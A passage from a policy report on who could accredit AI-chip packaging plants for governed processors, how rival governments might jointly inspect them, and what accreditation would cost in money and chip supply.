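The enforcement is more useful as a model. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and its clients then lose access to the more lenient licence review until they hire another. Exporters therefore have a reason to avoid laboratories with poor reputations, but because they choose and pay the laboratory, they also have a reason to avoid strict ones. A scheme for packaging plants could remove the incentive to avoid strict auditors by having the regulator assign them and pay them from a common fund.

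### Four possible approvers

| Approver | Access to foreign sites | Expertise | Independence | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | Poor outside close allies | Strong on site security | Independent of chipmakers, but part of a military | Weak: loss of defence orders |
| Export-control agency | Good where companies want a listing or licence | Strong on ownership and trade, weaker on factories | Independent of chipmakers, but exposed to politics | Strong |
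| Industry body with private auditors | Good, by contract | Strong if it hires specialists | Weak, because its members pay for it | Moderate: loss of a certificate |
| International inspectorate | Depends on a treaty | It would have to recruit and train | Best between rival states | Weak unless governments act |

A **defence agency** such as DMEA knows how to examine a chip site, though few of its accredited suppliers package anything like an AI processor. Its main handicap is that it belongs to a military. Taiwan might welcome its inspectors, but a customer in the Gulf or South-East Asia could reasonably wonder whether they were also gathering intelligence.

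An **export-control agency** can do the most damage to a company that cheats. BIS can refuse licences or put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter export controls.

But BIS's decisions change with the politics of trade. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of H200-class chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. It published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A plant that lost its approval could plausibly claim that trade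 policy was the reason.

An **industry body** may be able to start approving sites soonest. The GSMA's auditors have already certified plants belonging to ASE, Amkor and SPIL for work with SIM keys, and companies accept those audits because their customers insist on them. However, an industry body's independence is doubtful when it judges its largest members. If TSMC failed an audit, withdrawing its certificate would stop much of the world's supply of AI processors, and an association funded by chip companies would be under great pressure to find an alternative to withdrawal. A government would face that pressure too, but it would at least have to answer to people outside the industry.

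An **international inspectorate** would start with no staff who know how to audit advanced packaging, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies it would inspect. It could enter sites only where governments had agreed to let it, and it would have to refer violations to those governments for punishment. Its advantage is that no single government would control it.

To enforce export controls, it would probably be best for BIS to make approval compulsory, DMEA to help write the security standard, and private auditors to do most of the inspections, with BIS staff repeating a few to check the auditors. This arrangement could work without China's consent, which an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would need.

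### Why one side's approval is not enough

Under such an agreement, each government would rely on governance features in the other's chips. If Washington approved a packaging plant in Taiwan, Beijing would still worry that the plant had secretly made a few thousand processors without working counters for American laboratories. It would also worry that chips sold to China might contain a hidden way to shut them down or spy on their users.

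Chinese officials have already raised the second concern. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, when the Senate moved to put the Chip Security Act and companion measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced the restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

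The US government would have the same difficulty with plants in China that package Chinese AI chips. BIS excludes any company with a Chinese parent from its approved list, however good the company's controls are. Even without that rule, the US government would have little reason to believe a Chinese agency's assurance that every processor from a Chinese plant had a working counter.

An approval is least convincing for chips that the approver's own side will use, because a government has the most to gain by cheating on those chips. Better security at the plant does not solve this, since a well-guarded site run by people loyal to one government could be a very good place to make secret exceptions.

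Even friendly governments limit how far they accept one another's checks. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement, which do not include China, recognise each other's certificates for secure products, but generally only at the less demanding levels of evaluation. At higher levels, a government may want its own laboratory to repeat the evaluation.

### Joint inspection

Rival governments could instead inspect the plants together. The flexHEG memo of 2024 mentioned factory inspections but did not specify who would do them. Each side could station inspectors at every plant, where they would jointly count the dies, memory stacks and finished packages. Each side would also pick its own random sample to examine in a laboratory at home. If the design of the guarantee processor were published, as Petrie and Aarne propose, both laboratories could check their samples against it.

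The two sides could also share control of the certificates. If a processor needed a signature from each government's secure device before it would run at full speed, neither government could secretly certify extra chips for itself. But either could stop production by refusing to sign, so the agreement would need a deadline for objections and a neutral referee.

The plant's secrets are a more serious obstacle. The United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chipmaking technology from China, and TSMC is unlikely to want Chinese officials beside its CoWoS packaging machines. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They monitored what left the plants, but not the production lines. At Votkinsk, the Americans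 used an X-ray machine to check that large containers did not hold a banned missile.

Inspectors at the gate of a packaging plant could similarly count and X-ray packages, read their identities and test their licence controls, but they could not tell whether someone had copied a key inside the plant. Two-party control of the gate would therefore work best with chips that generate their own secrets and receive their certificates later.

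#### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Ansari took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model for detecting tampering with chips. The comparison fits a packaging plant better than it fits most of AI. Nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it, as an auditor would compare dies with packages. Leading AI processors, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of expensive facilities. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in one respect, because each chip can have its own identity.

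Nuclear inspections also offer precedents for working around political disputes. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan although it does not recognise Taiwan as a state. China would probably resist any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a government, but one like the IAEA's might get inspectors into the most important plants.

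The comparison with IAEA safeguards fails for the United States and China. Compulsory safeguards apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. Under an AI agreement, the two leading powers would have to submit their own best technology to inspection, which is much closer to arms control between equals than to IAEA safeguards.

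Chips also change faster than nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1970, but BIS wrote its rule with a transistor limit that rises over time. An inspectorate would have to revise its thresholds and retrain its staff for almost every generation of processor. The accounting methods that work for uranium also would not reveal that someone had copied a key.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while IAEA safeguards inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. A government could likewise show inspectors a packaging plant that follows the rules and run another in secret. A packaging line is easier to hide than a leading-edge foundry, so a joint inspectorate would also need to count wafers and memory stacks at the factories that make them, including those in China.

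## What accreditation would cost in money and supply

There seems to be no public price for accrediting a chip plant. The few DoD figures that people tend to quote when arguing about the cost of trusted chips mostly cover purchases of chips or machinery.

### What DoD's money bought

The best-known figure is the $3.1 billion ceiling on the ten-year contract that DoD gave GlobalFoundries in 2023. The initial award was only $17.3 million, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The contract gives DoD and its contractors access to the processes at the company's US plants, ready-made circuit designs, prototypes and volume production. DoD would have to pay for most of this even if it had no security concerns, so the cost of protecting the chips is probably a small part of the total.

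The Trusted Foundry program's own budget line was much smaller, at $33.3 million in fiscal 2013 and $34.7 million in 2014, with $27.2 million requested for 2015. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), the 2013 money paid for part of a new foundry contract, work on reverse-engineering chips, and a wider range of trusted parts and processes. The NSA paid the rest of the foundry contract from its own budget. DMEA also accredited 14 new suppliers that year, but the document lists them under a different project, so the Trusted Foundry line may leave out much of the cost of accreditation.

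SkyWater's contract for its Florida packaging site, worth up to $190 million over five years, paid for tooling and building work. Defense and Munitions reports that SkyWater obtained accreditation although the contract did not require it. This suggests the company thought approval was worth the cost, but the $190 million is a price for packaging capacity and does not show what accreditation cost.

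The only estimates of the cost of security itself are for a classified overlay, a set of extra steps that keeps secret information safe on a commercial production line. They range from $200 million to $5 billion. Coleman's panel, which reported them in 2023, said they were not credible without analysis and justification. It also pointed out that a classified overlay mainly concerns data handling and does not need separate fabrication lines, which makes the upper figure hard to explain.

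A governed AI chip doesn't need a secret layout, so much of a classified overlay would be unnecessary, but its packagers would have to account for every die and protect the equipment that loads keys. The range is still useful for testing whether the answer changes if security turns out to be very expensive.

### Inspectors and equipment for 15 sites

A bottom-up estimate is also possible. Suppose a scheme covers 15 packaging and test sites, the upper end of the likely range for NVIDIA's processors, and stations ten inspectors at each, enough to keep two on duty day and night. At $250,000 a year per inspector, including travel and overheads, they would cost $37.5 million a year, slightly more than the Trusted Foundry budget line in 2014.

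If each plant also spent $20 million over five years on cameras, scrap tracking, secure key storage and extra staff, the five-year total would be just under $490 million. These inputs are guesses, but even twice that total would be below $1 billion.

Inspectors would cost $2.5 million per site per year, nearly 200 times the roughly $13,000 that DCSA spends on the average cleared facility. A scheme with a few important sites can afford to inspect each one much more closely.

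### How many processors, and at what price

Reliable totals for AI processor shipments are hard to find, but packaging capacity gives an upper limit. The market-research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Outside packagers could add 50,000 to 60,000, for an industry total of nearly 200,000.

The number of processors per wafer depends on the size of the package. As 张 reported in *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC already mass-produces packages whose base is five times the area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. Each base covers about 4,300 square millimetres, so roughly 12 fit on a wafer. At 200,000 wafers a month, the industry could package almost 29 million such processors a year.

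Actual output must be well below that, because plants reach their year-end capacity only at the end of the year, some lines package networking chips, and processor dies and memory are also in short supply. Smaller packages raise output, because more of them fit on a wafer. A cautious working figure is 15 million processors a year.

Prices are less certain, because large buyers negotiate in private. A reasonable round number for a leading processor is $30,000, although cloud companies probably pay less for chips they design themselves. At that price, 15 million processors bring in $450 billion a year.

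The table spreads the panel's two estimates over five years of production. The smaller volume would suit a scheme that starts with exports or with one designer's newest chip.

| | 5 million processors a year | 15 million processors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Processors made in five years | 25 million | 75 million |
| Cost per processor if security costs $200 million | $8 | $2.67 |
| Cost per processor if security costs $5 billion | $200 | $67 |
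| Annual sales lost if output falls by 1% | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

Even the highest figure, $200, is less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 processor. The estimate for 15 sites is about $6.50 per processor at the larger volume. If the $5 billion covered only one company and five companies each had to pay it, the cost would rise to $333 per processor, or just over 1%.

### When delay costs more than security

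The last row of the table shows why supply matters more than the security budget. If a plant cannot make up lost production, the sales it loses will exceed the cost of security once

*f* > *S* / (*N* × *P*),

where *f* is the share of output lost, *S* is the total security bill, *N* is the number of processors made over the period and *P* is their price. With *S* at $5 billion, *N* at 75 million and *P* at $30,000, the threshold is 0.22%, or about 19 hours of production a year. With *S* at $200 million, it is about 47 minutes.

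Lost sales overstate the harm somewhat, because a plant that packages fewer processors also uses less memory and fewer dies, which somebody may be able to use later. If the loss were only half the sale price, the thresholds would double, to about 39 hours and an hour and a half. Both would still be far shorter than the disruption a badly planned inspection could cause.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on its type. Suppose the plant holds each lot for three days while reviewers compare its records. The first deliveries arrive three days late, but after that the plant ships as many processors a week as before. At any time, about 123,000 finished processors worth $3.7 billion would be waiting. At a 10% annual cost of capital, the hold would cost $370 million a year, or about $25 per processor. Buyers would lose a little more, because each processor would start work three days later but become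 obsolete on the same date.

A check that slows the busiest machine costs far more than a three-day hold. Suppose final test takes ten minutes per processor and the governance checks add six seconds. If the plant has no spare testers, it will finish 1% fewer processors. At 15 million processors a year, that means $4.5 billion in lost sales, or 12 times the cost of the hold.

The plant could avoid most of that loss by buying more testers in advance. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, with 10% to 20% of it, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TrendForce expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 60% by 2027. If this year's budget pays for that growth, each extra 1% of capacity costs roughly $100 million to $210 million,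 a small fraction of the sales it would protect.

Even a plant with enough money may be unable to get the machines for a new test in time if it learns about the test six months before the deadline. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment. The regulator should therefore publish its test requirements well before it enforces them.

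Coleman's panel recommended using a British workplace-safety rule to decide how much protection to buy. The rule is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The panel knew of no DoD program that had made chips by reducing risk regardless of cost. For a packaging plant, the rule favours installing cameras above the reject bins, because they don't slow production, and counts against any check that needs time on a machine already running day and night.

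### How short packaging really is

A slower packaging line reduces the world's supply of AI processors only if packaging is the bottleneck. It apparently was in July, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's call that packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed a competing packaging technology, because more packaging capacity would let TSMC sell more wafers.

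SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that cloud companies would buy more processors if they could, but that the main limit on supply has moved from packaging to the capacity for making advanced logic and memory chips, with TSMC's 3 nm process among the worst bottlenecks. If that is right, some packaging lines will have idle time, and a modest slowdown there would have little effect on chip supply.

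The two accounts are compatible, because supply can fall short at several steps at once and the tightest step can change within months. TSMC's head of advanced packaging, He Jun, said in August that CoWoS capacity had doubled three years running and that the gap with demand was narrowing, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026). He expected one kind of substrate, the board under the package, to be the next big shortage after memory. TrendForce expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026 and to ease further in 2027.

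Accreditation would therefore cost the most if it slowed plants down now, and would probably cost less from 2028, so it makes sense to begin with work that doesn't interrupt production, such as writing the standard and training auditors. But a real surplus could take a long time to arrive. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, although he conceded that it might dip before then.

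### Losing suppliers

A rule can also cut supply by excluding plants that can do the work. According to TrendForce's figures, companies other than TSMC would have about 30% of CoWoS capacity by the end of 2026. If TSMC's plants won approval by the deadline but approval for the others took a month longer, the industry would lose about 375,000 processors, worth $11 billion. That is more than twice the panel's highest estimate for security.

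TSMC couldn't easily take over work from competitors waiting for accreditation, because its own lines are full, but it could charge more while they waited. Large companies with big compliance departments would probably cope better with a short deadline than small ones, and object to it less.

DoD's experience suggests that accreditation can exclude plants for a long time. The National Academies committee found that the Trusted Foundry program had limited DoD's choice of partners, because the advanced industry did not use the program's approved locations. The committee advised DoD to learn to use commercial plants without imposing barriers that could make US manufacturing less competitive. A packaging scheme could do more damage than the DoD rule did, because DoD's custom chips were a tiny share of the market, whereas governed processors might be most of what their plants produce.

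The same risk is a reason to let suppliers choose how to meet the standard. Coleman's panel wanted DoD to standardise its security overlays and let each manufacturer decide whether to offer them as a product. Several suppliers, including some in allied countries such as Taiwan and Japan, could then compete for the work. That would suit AI chips well, provided the regulator checked results, such as whether dies were missing or keys exposed, rather than requiring a particular factory layout.

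### Approving existing plants or building new ones

Accrediting an existing plant mostly means adding people, records and a few secure rooms, while moving the work to an approved country means building another plant. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) says a new chip facility can cost several billion dollars and take two to five years to start operating. SPIL's new CoWoS plant in Taiwan, at about $3.1 billion, is consistent with that cost estimate.

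If a government required 15 existing sites to be replaced with new ones at SPIL's price, construction would cost about $47 billion, nearly 100 times the estimate for inspecting the old sites. Spread over 75 million processors, that is $620 each, or about 2% of the price. Buyers could probably afford that, but time would be a bigger problem, because the old plants package about $450 billion worth of processors a year and would have to keep running until the new ones were ready.

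Running costs would rise too. TSMC expects its newer overseas plants to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the initial reduction would come to $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion a year. Most of that cost comes from wafer fabrication, so packaging alone would probably add less. Even so, the added cost of operating abroad could exceed the five-year cost of inspectors within a few months.

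#### The new US plants

Some relocation is happening without an accreditation scheme. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum to bring packaging and testing to Amkor's planned site in Peoria, Arizona (TSMC, 2024). Twenty months later, they turned it into a ten-year agreement, which Amkor (2026) describes as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing services. Amkor gives no price or volume, and warns in the same announcement that it may not build the campus on time, at the expected cost or at all. The warning is standard legal language, but a regulator should take it seriously before setting a compliance deadline that depends on the site.

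Besides NVIDIA's advance payment, Amkor has a $407 million award from the Commerce Department to help with the cost, including $7 million for training workers. Commerce's awards cover between 4.6% and 38.8% of each project's capital cost, which implies that Amkor's plant will cost between $1 billion and almost $9 billion.

In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion for wafer and packaging plants in Arizona. Wei said the money would pay for four or more new plants but gave no firm schedule. By October, according to 张, TSMC was considering Texas too. But it planned 13 new wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. A scheme that accepted only American plants would conflict with the industry's plans for the rest of the decade.

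The US government has meanwhile cut its funding for chip research. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had cancelled chip research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of $11 billion Congress had provided. The $7.8 billion covers more than packaging, but Commerce also cancelled or paused awards under the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program, and had no detailed plan for meeting the program's legal requirements.

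These cuts do not stop the plants already under construction, because a separate manufacturing program funds them. That program had funded 49 projects by July 2026. The research program could have been a useful place to test die tracking or secure provisioning on a real packaging line without interrupting anyone's sales. Without it, a scheme for AI chips would probably need to fund its own pilot.

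Companies can save money by building security into new plants, because a camera above a reject bin or a wall around the key-loading equipment is much easier to install before production starts than after. Regulators should therefore give companies a draft standard while they are still designing their plants, even if the rule will not take effect for years.

### Buyers who choose ungoverned chips

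Few buyers would give up a leading processor to save $6.50, or even $200. They might if governed processors arrived months late, or if they feared that the governance features would shut down their data centres. Accreditation could increase or reduce that fear, which is about the features themselves. For example, an independently inspected plant may reassure a foreign customer who worries about hidden backdoors.

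If 2% of buyers switched to ungoverned processors, the makers of governed processors would lose $9 billion a year in sales. The larger problem for governance is that 300,000 processors a year would operate outside the scheme, enough for three clusters of 100,000. A rule that made the remaining 98% slightly more secure could leave regulators knowing less about AI development overall.

Buyers have alternatives to governed processors. In 2024, the National Academies committee already cited reports that Chinese AI processors rivalled NVIDIA's A100. Buyers can also keep old processors running longer or rent computing power from a company in a country without the rule. The current shortage limits such switching, because makers of other advanced processors compete for the same scarce memory and manufacturing capacity. But the shortage also means that an ungoverned processor will sell quickly.

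The best protection is to apply the rule to all leading processors from the same plants. If only exports needed accredited packaging, a designer might offer two versions of each product and send the ungoverned one to domestic customers. The plant would then have to keep the two versions apart, which would cost money and create a new opportunity for fraud.

### Ways to limit the harm

Regulators could combine several measures to keep processors moving while plants qualify.

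| Measure | How it protects supply | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit provisioning first | Packaging continues as before | Good dies can still go missing |
| Phase in deadlines with new processor models | Existing models stay on sale | Older models lack the full protection |
| Give provisional approval | Plants can work while they wait for a full audit | Early batches rely on a short inspection |
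| Require two approved sites per step | One closure does not stop production | The start may slip until the second site is ready |

Provisioning looks like the best-value step to accredit first. The equipment is small, and a packaging company can install it without moving its main production line. If each of 15 sites spent $5 million on it, the total would be $75 million, or $1 per processor over five years. Some ASE, Amkor and SPIL plants have already passed the GSMA's audits for similar work. Thieves could still steal dies, but the dies would be worth much less if processors needed activation after delivery.

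The accreditation requirement should be phased in by product. A designer would have to use accredited packaging for any processor it launched after a certain date, but could keep its existing arrangements for older models until sales ended. NVIDIA replaces its main processors about every two years, so most new production would come under the rule fairly soon. A single deadline for all models would be simpler to enforce, but buyers would rush to order before it, and plants would all need auditors in the same few months.

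Provisional approval, like the GSMA's nine-month certificate, deals with that queue. But temporary approval could become permanent because nobody wants to stop a plant that makes $2 billion worth of processors a month. BIS has already extended the provisional status of chip designers. A provisional approval for packagers should therefore expire automatically, and the designer should keep a list of every processor made under it. If the full audit found an exposed key or missing dies, the designer could withhold or revoke the certificates of the affected processors.

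Regulators should check whether the approved plants together could still meet demand if the largest one closed for a month. Requiring two approved sites per step does not ensure this, because if one site handles 95% of the work and the other 5%, the second cannot replace the first. Approved plants will often fail this test while packaging capacity is this scarce.

The two sites should also have different owners where possible, though this may not be possible yet for the largest packages. Wei said in October that he thought no company except TSMC was mass-producing packages with a base five times the single-exposure area. Two TSMC sites would protect against a fire or a failed audit at one site, but not against a dispute with TSMC itself. If no second owner can do the work yet, it would be better to start with one and approve another later than to delay the whole scheme.

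A reasonable timetable would accredit provisioning within the first year, using provisional approvals, while plants began reporting their die counts without penalty for early problems. Full accreditation of wafer test, packaging and final test would apply to the first new generation of processors launched at least two years after the standard was published. The regulator should postpone this second stage if approved plants could not yet handle nearly all the expected output, but it should set the threshold in advance, at perhaps 95%, so that companies could not obtain a delay merely by failing to apply.
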